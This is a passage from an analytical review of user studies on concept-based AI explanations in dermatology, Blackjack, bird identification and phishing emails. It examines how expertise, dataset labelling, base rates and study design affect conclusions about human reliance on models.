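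Overruling half of the mistakes is better than always deferring to the model. However, no doctors worked without the model, so they might have caught more or fewer mistakes on their own. No doctors saw the label without the concepts either, so the study can't show whether the concepts helped. The group with saliency maps scored 81.7% and the group without them scored 75.0%, but with six people in each group, the difference was not significant.

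Seven of the doctors changed at least one concept, making 93 changes in total. Two of them made almost 60 of these, so the results reflect those two more than dermatologists in general. Furby and colleagues counted 48 changes as error corrections because the doctor adjusted the concept only once for that image and moved it close to "absent" or "present". They classed the other 45 as adjustments, made when a doctor was unsure or wanted to see how the model's output would change.

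Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's label. The doctors' changes generally made the concepts more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the concepts differently from how a person would. This is a more awkward form of the vocabulary problem, because a doctor may recognise every word on the screen and correct the concepts without changing the model's diagnosis.

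Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often doctors agreed with the model. Doctors agreed with the model's first label 65.6% of the time when they had changed a concept and 81.8% of the time when they hadn't, a significant difference (p = 0.03, one-tailed). Since 65.6% is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%, they argue that changing concepts helped doctors trust the model the right amount.

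This conclusion doesn't follow. The paper attributes the two figures to two groups of participants, but the counts show that they come from two sets of answers, 32 with slider changes and 88 without. Doctors chose when to use the sliders, and were most likely to do so when the model's label looked wrong. Disagreement with the label may therefore have caused the changes. Doctors who used the sliders were right on 78.6% of all their images, and those who never did were right on 78.0%.

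Agreement is also a doubtful measure of trust, especially for experts. Two dermatologists looking at an obvious melanoma will agree whether or not they trust each other. The doctors in this study said they had put little weight on the model's predictions, but they could still have agreed with most of them.

### The Blackjack players

For the lay study, Furby and colleagues recruited 104 people, mostly university staff and students. They had varying experience with Blackjack, but none played professionally. Each played one game alone and then 14 with a model that recommended whether to take a card, stop or surrender. The model's concepts included the total value of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. The researchers scored each move against a published strategy guide, so luck did not affect accuracy.

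Each of the eight groups had one of two models and one of four displays. One model chose the right move 98.9% of the time in testing. The researchers weakened the other by training it on cards with a different design for the aces and sevens, which reduced its accuracy to 81.3%. Players saw only the recommendation, the recommendation with concepts, concepts they could change, or changeable concepts with saliency maps.

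Showing the concepts appeared to help. With the accurate model, players made the right move 84.6% of the time without concepts and 91.0% with them. With the weaker model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. The combined improvement was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), which only checks for a difference in the expected direction, but would not have been significant in a two-tailed test.

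Letting people change the concepts added nothing clear. Of the 52 players who could do so, 23 made a total of 243 changes, about two thirds of them with the weaker model. Those who made changes were slightly more accurate than the other players, but not significantly so. (The paper's table gives the opposite order, apparently because two labels are switched. It lists 83.3% as the average for players who made changes, yet every subgroup of these players scored at least 83.4%.)

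Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of moves where they had changed a concept and 77.1% of other moves. The doctors showed the reverse pattern, and Furby and colleagues took the players' result as a sign that changing concepts can make lay people trust a model too much. But they counted a player as agreeing if the final move matched any recommendation the model had given, before or after the changes. On the moves with changes, only 76.7% matched the first recommendation, about the same as on the other moves. The extra agreement came from moves where the player's changes had altered the model's recommendation, so it is hardly a sign that players were deferring to the model.

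Players followed the accurate model too little. They agreed with it on 80.1% of moves, although it was right on 98.9%. They agreed with the weaker model on 74.6% of moves, and it was right on 81.3%. Agreement was therefore about 19 points below accuracy for the better model and about 7 points below for the weaker one. Furby and colleagues compare overall agreement with accuracies of 99.8% and 96.4%, but these are the shares of concepts, rather than moves, that the models got right.

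On a questionnaire about the quality of the explanations, the players gave an average of 0.75 and the doctors 0.68, and 0.68 is a typical score for that questionnaire. Furby and colleagues suggest that doctors used the model purely as a second opinion, while lay people may follow a model when they are unsure. This is plausible, but the two studies can't establish it, because almost everything else differed too. The doctors' model was wrong on three images out of ten, while the players had better models and could see their score and learn from it. The players also had the expertise that matters most for concept explanations, because anyone who can add up can check the total of a hand of cards, while checking whether a patch of skin shows "plaque" takes training.

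### Physicians and the public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger pair of studies, which tested both 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin disease. The physicians had practised for six years on average. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

Participants in the study saw one of four displays, none of which was a concept explanation. The first gave only the model's prediction and its confidence. The other three each added one of the following: a heat map of the image, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that could also interpret images. These written explanations often mentioned features that dermatologists use, such as an irregular border, so they read much like concept explanations. However,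 GPT-4V wrote them to justify a prediction that another model had already made. The features it mentioned were not used to calculate the prediction, and users couldn't change them.

Lay people decided whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. The model classified ten of the images correctly. People's average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the model to 75.8% with it. They would have scored 83.3% by copying every prediction, so they sometimes rejected correct predictions, even though they seemed too deferential on other images.

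The written explanations increased the model's influence whether it was right or wrong. When it was right, they raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. Because the model made ten correct predictions for every two wrong ones, average accuracy rose more with the written explanations (7.7 points) than with the prediction alone (4.8 points). However, a direct comparison of final accuracy found no significant difference between the four displays.

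These figures also show that whether explanations help depends on how often the model is right. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanations added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of model accuracy, the explanations would improve the average for any model that was right more than about 58% of the time. An average may be the wrong measure here, because a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary appointment.

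In one misleading example, the model classified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. Xu and colleagues say GPT-4V's explanations rarely included invented signs, but often mentioned ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A dermatologist could judge whether the asymmetry was enough to cause concern, while a lay person could see only that the explanation seemed to fit the picture.

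### Did the physicians resist the model's mistakes?

The physicians had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each image, using an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases. They also used a different model, which was right on about 79% of the images. Xu and colleagues say the two studies are not directly comparable.

| | Dermatology doctors | Blackjack players | Primary care physicians | Lay people judging moles |
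|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 104 | 153 | 623 |
| Possible answers | 2 | 3 | 445 diseases on the list | 2 |
| Model's accuracy | 70% | 99% or 81% | about 79% | 83% |
| Accuracy without the model | Not tested | 74% (first game only) | 12% | 70% |
| Accuracy with the model | 78% | 84% | 33% | 76% |

Without the model, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time. With the model, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The larger rise for the three diagnoses suggests that many physicians added the model's answer to their list without putting it first. Someone with their own opinion might use a second opinion this way. It also means that their first answers were right far less often than if they had copied the model.

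The most widely reported finding is that wrong AI predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the published study, Zewe writes that clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance". Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' training.

At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation, which is that accuracy can't fall below zero and the physicians started at 11.5%. If they were about as accurate as usual on the images that the model got wrong, their accuracy on those images could not have dropped by more than about 11.5 points. Lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. The number of possible answers also matters. When there are only two, anyone who switches to the model's wrong answer must be abandoning a correct one, so accuracy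 falls. A physician choosing among hundreds of diagnoses can switch from one wrong answer to the model's wrong answer, and this deference doesn't change the accuracy score.

Xu and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were wrong on every image that the model got wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Participants with more expertise in skin disease also tended to be less deferential.

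The comparison is valuable because both groups did the same task, but the measure doesn't separate deference from ignorance. A physician who ignored the model and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would usually count as deferential, because they would have about a three in four chance of missing all of the two or three images that the model got wrong. Someone who knows more dermatology would get more of those images right and count as less deferential, even if the model influenced both people equally. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants did worse before they saw the model's answers. A better measure would be how often people change their answer to match a wrong prediction.

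Explanations also influenced physicians. When the model's answer came before their own judgement, the share of physicians who deferred to it was 19 points higher among those who saw written explanations. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, describes the published study more cautiously than MIT does. Its account, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, says the effect of a persuasive explanation fades "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

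According to the preprint's abstract, physicians benefited whether or not the model was right, but the preprint's results show a benefit when the model was right and almost no change when it was wrong. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, which matches the preprint's averages. Physicians' first diagnoses improved by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written explanations. However, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 in favour of written explanations, so this is weak evidence that explanations harm physicians' diagnoses.

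### Varying expertise within one task

To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers need people with different levels of knowledge to do the same task with the same model. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues did this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), with 136 participants whose skill at identifying birds varied. An AI system suggested a species to each participant and explained the suggestion in ordinary language, as in the example of the mole. The researchers varied how assertive the explanations were and whether they were correct.

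The study's main innovation was to pair correct advice with incorrect explanations. Most research on overreliance concerns wrong advice, where rejecting the explanation leads to a better decision. When the advice is right and the explanation is wrong, checking the explanation can lead to a worse decision. An expert who notices that the bird lacks the striped chest mentioned in the explanation may reject the right species, while a novice who misses the error accepts it. An expert who already knows the species can ignore the explanation. Concept bottleneck models produce this combination whenever they get a concept wrong but the label right.

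*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* reports that incorrect explanations and people's expertise both influenced how much people relied on the AI and how well the human-AI team performed. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), by Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, covers the same subject and also has 136 participants, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises a separate study by Spitzer and colleagues, in which people classified architectural styles. Incorrect explanations reduced team performance and left people worse at the task when they later worked alone. This lasting harm suggests that people had learned the wrong features, which is a greater danger for novices than for people who already know the right ones.

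Research on physicians with different training mostly concerns AI advice without explanations. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the diagnostic accuracy of non-expert physicians from 43.8% to 53.9%. Trainees from outside dermatology improved more, from 30.7% to 54.7%, so with AI they were about as accurate as the whole group. We would expect this if people with less knowledge have more to gain.

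Medical training doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice, though. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they judged written cases using systematically biased predictions. In contrast, Xu and colleagues' physicians seemed resilient. The low starting point in that study may explain part of the conflict.

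A person's knowledge also varies from one question to the next, and some researchers measure it for each question. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with the help of an AI system. They rated its explanations as more useful than no explanation only for claims they had never come across. Familiarity with a claim did not change how often they agreed with the AI, so there was no sign that they deferred to it more on unfamiliar claims.

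Most of these studies rely on people's own reports of what they know, which can be wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked participants how well they knew the answer to each problem. One group saw arguments both for and against a language model's answer. When people in this group said they knew the answer immediately, their accuracy was only 61.5%.

*Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) avoids self-reports by using two sets of handwritten digits, one with the familiar 0 to 9 and the other with the numerals of Kannada, a language of southern India. A person who reads only the familiar digits is an expert on one set and a novice on the other, so comparing their results on the two sets holds general ability and attitude to AI constant. The paper also cites a study by Searston and Tangen in which fingerprint examiners were faster and more accurate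 than novices at matching fingerprints, but did no differently from novices on upside-down faces. If expertise is this narrow, a study with "doctors" may not include any experts at the task being studied. For example, a primary care physician has expertise in medicine but is hardly an expert at judging skin images if they are right on 11.5% of them.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the model

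Researchers also use "expert" for people who know about machine learning. Someone who builds classifiers knows that a concept value may reflect a quirk of the training data, but may not be able to recognise a bone spur. A radiologist can recognise one, but may assume that the model's bone-spur concept matches their own. Fel and colleagues compared machine-learning experts with lay people, but both groups judged fragments of everyday images, so the comparison did not test domain expertise.

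Experts and lay people want different things from an explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which 36 people with various backgrounds assessed a system that builds models automatically. Machine-learning experts examined the system's steps and intermediate data. Participants from outside machine learning preferred a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complicated one. A study that recruits computer-science students as its "experts" may therefore favour explanations that doctors would not use.

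People experienced with explanation tools may also benefit less from another explanation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added explanations written by a language model to visualisations of how AI systems reach their outputs. Among its 128 participants, more frequent users of such tools reported smaller gains in understanding (r = −0.23). Domain experts similarly have less to gain, but this correlation is weak, and the study measured how well people felt they understood rather than how well they actually understood.

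The two kinds of expertise are also easy to confuse within a study. Among Furby and colleagues' Blackjack players, those with more experience of the game also tended to have more experience with computers. If the experienced players had used the concepts better, either kind of experience could have been the reason. The doctors' computer experience varied widely, but twelve doctors were too few to separate the effects. Kim and colleagues' *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), which studied users of the bird-identification app Merlin, is one of the few studies to treat knowledge of birds and knowledge of AI separately.

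Neither kind of expertise guarantees that a person will check anything. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 8 experts and 12 novices used AI to build predictive models and then answered questions about the result. No novice scored above 60%. The experts' average score was more than twice the novices', but three of the eight experts scored zero. Those three had the knowledge to follow what the AI was doing and apparently didn't use it. An average for experts can hide this split, especially in a group of six or twelve.

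### Which differences are well supported?

The best-supported difference is that people who know less have more to gain from a model's help. The trial with non-expert physicians found this, and the ratings in the fact-checking study are consistent with it. There is weaker evidence that people who know less also defer more to the model. Xu and colleagues found this among medical students, but their measure partly reflects knowledge, and the fact-checking study found no difference in agreement.

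The evidence that experts resist a model's mistakes is mixed. Furby and colleagues' doctors overruled about half of the mistakes, Xu and colleagues' physicians already had such low accuracy that mistakes could not reduce it much, and the clinicians who saw biased predictions did worse. It is also unclear whether explanations help experts more than predictions alone. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference, while Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, report a small improvement among dermatologists. According to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, only 3 of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to images of skin cancer tested how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

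The evidence on how domain experts use concept interventions rests on Furby and colleagues' twelve doctors, and mostly on the two who made almost 60 of the changes. No study described here gave experts and lay people the same images, with and without concepts, and compared how much the concepts helped each group. Such a study would need to be large because it has to measure a difference between two differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation between the benefit to experts and the benefit to lay people, it would need about 125 people in each of four groups, including 250 experts in total.

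## Why are so many studies about birds, and what does that leave out?

Finding 250 dermatologists for one study would be very hard, but there are plenty of skilled birdwatchers. In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) tested a new explanation method on several kinds of image, including medical ones. For the part that needed human experts, they chose birds, partly because they expected bird experts to be easier to find.

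Many studies use birds mainly because of CUB, a dataset of bird images labelled with concepts. Training a CBM requires images with concept labels, and few datasets have them. Bogani and colleagues trained their sparrow model's encoder on 28,470 concept values, all of which came with CUB. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, researchers have chosen datasets for concept explanations almost entirely because they have concept labels, and CUB is one of the two they use most.

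CUB's 200 species also make good test material. Many are hard to tell apart, so a model's help can make a difference, but each photograph has a definite right answer. People who have never heard of a Savannah sparrow can still see whether its chest is striped. The photographs contain no patient data, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Each study that used CUB also gave later researchers a reason to use it, because they could compare results. Kim and colleagues note in *Help Me Help the AI* that researchers have used CUB to develop and test a large share of the methods for explaining image classifiers, and they cite ten examples.

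### Concept labels that describe the species

CUB assigns concept labels by species, which is a bigger problem for studies with people than for tests of models. Bogani and colleagues point out that a bird seen from behind is still labelled as having a striped chest if its species has one.

A participant who sees such a photograph might sensibly switch "striped chest" off because no chest is visible. But this is an error according to CUB's labels, and it pushes the model towards the wrong species. A study that scores corrections against those labels will therefore mark some careful participants wrong.

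The flaw also affects what the model learns. When the chest is out of sight, an encoder can match the label only by inferring the chest pattern from the rest of the bird. "Striped chest" may then mean that the bird looks like a species with a striped chest. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a related problem when they trained simple classifiers on the features of a standard network. CUB's concepts were much harder to learn than its species, even after they adjusted for how common each one was. This result casts doubt on the common assumption that a model recognises the stripes first and uses them to work out the species.

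Bogani and colleagues kept only photographs in which all the relevant parts of the bird were visible, and checked the concept labels by hand. They also trained the encoder on the other 198 species, so it could not learn to recognise the two sparrows and output memorised concepts for each.

Other changes made the concepts easier for participants but less faithful to what the encoder had learned. CUB's "brown crown" became "crested head", which the instructions defined as a small tuft or raised group of feathers. "Yellow nape", which refers to the back of the neck, became a warm-coloured eyebrow. Participants checking the model's "crested head" looked for a tuft of feathers, although the encoder had learned the concept from colour labels.

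The encoder was also poor at recognising the original concepts. Judging by the error rates that Bogani and colleagues report for 59 test photographs, about 38% of the concept values were wrong by the dataset's labels. The encoder marked about 54 of the 59 birds as having a striped chest, though only 30 of them were Savannah sparrows. The model still identified 81.4% of the birds because the predictor uses how strongly the encoder detects each concept. The screen showed only whether a concept was on or off. The photographs used in the study were easier, with no more than two of the six concepts wrong by the researchers' own labels when the model had the species right.

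### Four birders and two families of birds

Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX, a method that finds the parts of an image that a trained network relies on and learns rules about how those parts are arranged. For example, it might explain that an object is a teapot and not a vase because the spout is to the right of the handle. Its explanations combine a heat map of the parts with a rule in words.

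Three people with more than 20 years of birding experience helped prepare the materials. Four others then served as raters. Three of them were experienced in identifying or counting birds, and one was a professional bird photographer. The raters saw CUB photographs of four sparrow species and four blackbird species. For each bird, they ranked four explanations by usefulness: the heat map, the rule in words, the two combined, and an official description of the species. They generally ranked the combined explanation and the official description above the heat map or the rule alone.

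To see how far the raters agreed, Finzel and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed among the raters, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Each explanation seems to have counted as an item, so the 64 items, 32 from each family, probably came from 16 rankings of four explanations.

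Alpha was 0.44 overall, but 0.70 for the sparrows and 0.18 for the blackbirds. This means the raters disagreed 30% as much as chance would predict on the sparrows and 82% as much on the blackbirds. Finzel and colleagues take their results as evidence that the ratings were not due to chance, which is reasonable for the sparrows but much less convincing for the blackbirds.

The same four people did the same task with photographs from the same dataset, but how much they agreed depended heavily on the family of birds. A study of sparrows alone would have found that experts largely agree about which explanations are useful, while a study of blackbirds alone would have found that they hardly agree. If results don't carry over from sparrows to blackbirds, there is little reason to expect them to carry over from birds to tissue samples.

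The raters' expertise may not have matched the task well either. All eight species are North American, while the experts seem to have been based mostly in Germany. They also rated how useful the explanations were but were not asked to identify birds with them, so the study can't show whether CoReX improves an expert's decisions.

### One design in two domains

Bogani and colleagues have the best evidence on how much the domain matters, because they ran nearly the same experiment twice, with 363 lay people classifying emails and 342 classifying sparrows. Each participant judged ten items, five from each class. One group worked alone, a second saw the model's label, a third saw the label and six concepts, and a fourth could also change the concepts and see how the label changed.

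The emails were real messages in English, and participants decided whether each was legitimate or a phishing attempt. Three concepts pointed to phishing: a problem alert, time pressure and a request to open an attachment. The other three pointed to a legitimate email: news about an existing service or relationship, an operational tone and a request for a reply. In the bird study, participants saw three example photographs of each species before they started.

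| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no help | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with label only | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy with label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy with label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Participants who never changed a concept | 31 of 87 | 30 of 86 |
| Wrong concepts that participants changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that participants changed | 9% | 5% |
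| Accuracy on items where they changed a concept | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items where they changed nothing | 83% | 79% |

The gap between help with concepts and the label alone was about the same in the email and bird studies, at 2 to 4 percentage points, and was not significant in either. All three kinds of help were significantly better than none in the email study. In the bird study, both versions with concepts were significantly better than no help, but the label alone was not. These results don't show that concepts helped with birds but made no difference with emails.

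The results differ more when we separate the items the model got right from those it got wrong. For the emails the model got wrong, participants classified 55% correctly with the label alone and 68% when they also saw fixed concepts. For the emails it got right, the overall averages imply that both groups scored about 87%.

The pattern was reversed for the sparrows. When the model was right, accuracy rose from 74% with no help to 85% with the label, 90% with fixed concepts and 89% with changeable ones. When it was wrong, people who could change the concepts scored 60%. Based on the overall averages, the scores were roughly 70% for people with no help, 55% for those who saw only the label and 50% for those who saw fixed concepts. None of the differences on these birds was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but nothing suggests that just seeing the concepts helped anyone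 catch the model's mistakes.

This matters for high-stakes use, where explanations are usually meant to help people catch mistakes. The email result is encouraging and the sparrow result is not, though each depends on only a few misclassified items. A researcher who ran only one of the studies could have drawn either conclusion, depending on which one it was.

Mistakes in the concepts may also have made people doubt correct labels. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, Bogani and colleagues looked at photographs where the model had identified the species correctly. Among people who couldn't change the concepts, those who saw more wrong concepts tended to reject the right label more often, but there was no such tendency among people who could change them. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.042).

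### The third who never changed a concept

In both studies, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left these people out of the bird study, the average for changeable concepts rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049). They conclude that people have to use the interactive feature to get its full benefit.

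However, the comparison is no longer fair, because people who chose to experiment with the concepts may have been more motivated or better at the task, and the label-only group still includes everyone who would have ignored the feature. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it can't fully explain the result because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement in the email study.

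Their supplementary tables weaken this argument. Leaving out the people who never intervened increased the estimated benefit of changeable concepts, compared with no help, by 0.31 on the log-odds scale for birds and by about two-thirds as much, 0.21, for emails. We would see this pattern if motivated people did better in both studies. An organisation that introduces such a system will also have users who ignore the concepts, so the 83% for the whole group is a better guide to what it would gain.

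### What differs between sparrows and emails?

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are more likely to help when people find the task difficult and when the concepts are objective and easy to identify. Both conditions are plausible. Participants gave the highest confidence rating to 12% of their answers about birds and 25% of their answers about emails. When two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts, they agreed on 90% of those in the bird photographs and 74% of those in the emails.

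But the two domains differ in how familiar they are, how clear their concepts are, and whether they use text or images. With only two domains, we can't tell which difference matters. To separate their effects, a study would need at least a familiar task with clear concepts and an unfamiliar one with vague concepts.

The way CUB labels concepts could also explain why changing concepts went with higher accuracy for birds but not for emails. CUB labels them by species, so every Savannah sparrow has the same six values and every Le Conte's sparrow has the opposite six. When Bogani and colleagues gave the predictor these values, it identified all 59 test birds correctly. So whenever the sparrow model predicts the wrong species, at least one concept must be wrong by those labels, and correcting all the concepts will always fix the prediction.

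For emails, by contrast, correcting every concept in the test set would have made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The predictor classified 93% of the test emails correctly with the dataset's own concept values and 92.3% with the encoder's. Participants could therefore make an email's explanation more accurate without making its label more accurate, as the dermatologists in Furby and colleagues' study did with skin images. Whether correcting concepts improves the labels in a new domain depends on how far the concepts determine the right answer.

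### When the concepts don't settle the diagnosis

Dermatology also has a dataset with ready-made concepts, called Derm7pt. It contains 1,011 images of skin taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. Each image has a diagnosis and a value for each of the seven features on a melanoma checklist, such as streaks, dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil. *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro, 2026) examines whether these features determine if a growth is a melanoma.

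They used rough set theory, which here amounts to sorting and counting. All images with the same values for the seven features form one profile. If every image in a profile has the same diagnosis, a model that uses only the features can classify them all correctly. If a profile contains both melanomas and other growths, the model has to give them all the same answer, so it can do no better than giving the more common one.

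The images formed 305 profiles. Of these, 255 were consistent and covered 705 images. The other 50 were mixed and covered 306 images, and choosing the more common diagnosis in each would get 226 of those right. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

(705 + 226) / 1,011 = 92.1%

A better network or longer training cannot raise this limit if the model passes on each feature as a definite category. A model that passes on probabilities can exceed the limit, but Nápoles and colleagues argue that it does so by using information from outside the named concepts, so the explanation on the screen would be incomplete.

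The limit of 92.1% is only 17 points above the 75.1% that a model would score by never diagnosing melanoma. The conflicts also affect melanomas most, with 136 of the 252 (54%) in mixed profiles, compared with 22% of the other growths. In nine profiles, the two diagnoses are equally common, so the features don't help tell them apart.

The limit for new patients is probably lower. Each profile has only about three images on average, and a profile with a single image can't contain a conflict. With more images, some of the profiles that now look consistent would turn out to be mixed.

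Some of the conflicts may be labelling mistakes, however. Nápoles and colleagues show images of a melanoma and a seborrhoeic keratosis with identical labels, which list hairpin-shaped blood vessels and none of the other features. But they describe the melanoma as having irregular pigmentation and a different pattern of vessels. They say dermatologists would have to confirm this description, but if it is right, correct labels would have distinguished the two images.

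Other conflicts reflect real disagreement between experts. Globules range gradually from regular to irregular, for example, and dermatologists don't all draw the line in the same place. A participant in a bird study who disagrees with the model about a striped chest can usually settle the matter by looking again, but two dermatologists may both look again and still disagree about whether globules are irregular. In that case, it isn't clear what would count as correcting the model.

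Bird studies therefore miss a situation that doctors would face regularly, in which every concept shown is right but the diagnosis is wrong. A doctor who carefully checks each concept would find nothing to correct and might trust the diagnosis more as a result. This can't happen with CUB's labels, because a wrong species always comes with a wrong concept. A bird study can test whether people find the model's concept errors, but not whether they recognize when the concepts aren't enough to determine the answer.

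Nápoles and colleagues suggest removing the conflicting images before training. One version of their cleaned dataset drops all 306, leaving 705 images, including only 116 of the 252 melanomas. This makes sense for comparing models, since no model of this type could classify all the conflicting images correctly. But a human study that used this version would leave out more than half of the melanomas, including those on which a concept explanation is most likely to mislead. Similarly, choosing only birds whose chests are visible makes a study easier to interpret but less like the real task.

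### Rare cases and unequal costs

In both of Bogani and colleagues' studies, half of the items belonged to each class. In most high-stakes work, the classes are much less balanced. Few of the moles that doctors look at are melanomas, and few transactions are fraudulent. When a class is rare, a prediction of that class is more likely to be wrong, even if the model's error rates stay the same.

Two numbers describe a model that looks for fraud. Its sensitivity is the share of fraudulent emails that it flags, and its specificity is the share of legitimate emails that it leaves alone. Each of Bogani and colleagues' participants saw five fraudulent and five legitimate emails, and the model was wrong about one of each, so both numbers were 80%. If a share p of all emails are fraudulent, the probability that a flagged email really is fraudulent is

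0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

When p is 50%, this comes to 80%, so a participant who believes every warning will be right four times out of five. Now suppose that 2% of emails are fraudulent. Out of 1,000 emails, the model flags 16 of the 20 fraudulent ones and 196 of the 980 legitimate ones. Only 16 of the 212 flagged emails, about 7.5%, are fraudulent.

The model still classifies 80% of all emails correctly, but more than nine in ten of its warnings are now false. A developer could make the model flag fewer emails, but it would then miss more of the fraudulent ones. With 2% fraud, the explanation would be useful mostly for helping people dismiss false alarms quickly, and each participant in the email study saw only one false alarm.

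An explanation can raise accuracy in a balanced study but lower it in practice. Suppose, as an invented example, that people who see only the label get 85% of fraudulent emails and 85% of legitimate ones right. Concepts make them more suspicious, so they get 90% of the fraudulent emails right but only 83% of the legitimate ones. Accuracy then rises from 85% to 86.5% in a balanced study, where half the emails are fraudulent, but falls to about 83% when only 2% are.

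Accuracy also doesn't reflect how bad each mistake is. Suppose that missing a fraudulent email is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With the label alone, people miss 3 fraudulent emails in 1,000 and raise 147 false alarms, which is as bad as 297 false alarms. With concepts, they miss 2 and raise about 167 false alarms, which is as bad as about 267, so the concepts help overall even though people make more mistakes with them. To predict the effect in a real setting, we need people's accuracy on each class separately, the base rate, and how bad each kind of mistake is.

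Derm7pt has the same problem. Nápoles and colleagues offer a second cleaned version that keeps all the melanomas and removes only the conflicting images of other growths, because missing a melanoma is worse than a false alarm. (The highest possible accuracy on this version is 100%, since removing those images leaves no conflicts. The 83.2% they give as the limit is the share of images kept.) The doctors' scores in Furby and colleagues' study suggest that they saw equal numbers of melanomas and harmless growths, so even a study with experts and medical images can have an unrealistic base rate.

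Rare features are also hard for a model to learn. Only 50 of the 1,064 emails used to train Bogani and colleagues' encoder asked the reader to open an attachment, and in testing the encoder detected this request in just 7% of the emails that contained it. This is less of a problem for the sparrow features, because even the rarest of the six appeared in 323 training photographs. In medicine, the most important sign may be a rare one, and a model will often have had few examples to learn it from.

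### Information outside the image, and answers that come late

A dermatologist can ask whether a mole has changed, feel it and compare it with the patient's other moles. Most studies give participants only the information the model has, which removes one of the main reasons for keeping a person involved. A doctor who has more information might be right to reject the model's diagnosis even when every concept behind it is correct.

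Bogani and colleagues deliberately removed this kind of information from their emails. A suspicious sender's address is strong evidence of phishing, but it was not among the model's concepts, so they deleted all the addresses and replaced names with placeholders. They explain that people could otherwise have classified the emails without paying attention to the model, and that they were not trying to simulate a realistic email task. This is a sound choice for comparing the conditions. However, people without help, who scored 76%, would probably do better in their own inboxes, so the model's help may look more valuable in the study than it would be there.

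In high-stakes domains, the right answer is also often not available promptly. Researchers can score an answer about a CUB photograph immediately because the dataset names the species. A doctor who removes a mole has to wait for a laboratory result, and one who leaves it alone may never learn whether that was right. Studies that use only cases with laboratory results will tend to leave out moles that looked too harmless to test. Even for emails, the right answer was not always clear. Bogani and colleagues dropped some emails that the model had misclassified because they suspected the dataset's labels were wrong.

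### Birds as a real domain

Birds are still a reasonable subject for some purposes, because many people identify them outside experiments, often with a model's help. Merlin, a phone app with more than a million downloads, identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 of its users for *Help Me Help the AI*. Seven had been birding for more than a few years or worked with birds.

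Each interview lasted about an hour. Participants saw three of Merlin's actual identifications, one correct and two wrong, with four kinds of explanation: a heat map, similar photographs, a list of concepts, and matches between parts of the photograph and parts of other birds. The explanations were mock-ups, because the researchers had no access to Merlin's models. The interviews therefore show what users thought they wanted, but not whether the explanations would have improved their identifications.

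Participants liked the concepts because they resembled the way birders identify birds and teach one another, but several found them too generic. The mock-ups used concepts such as "long beak" and "white body", and one participant suggested more specific terms such as "rump" and "wingbars". Lay participants probably wouldn't raise this complaint, since they don't know those terms. Some users also found the numbers attached to the concepts confusing or overwhelming. Fourteen of the 20 named the matched parts as their favourite, partly because they could see on the photograph what the explanation referred to.

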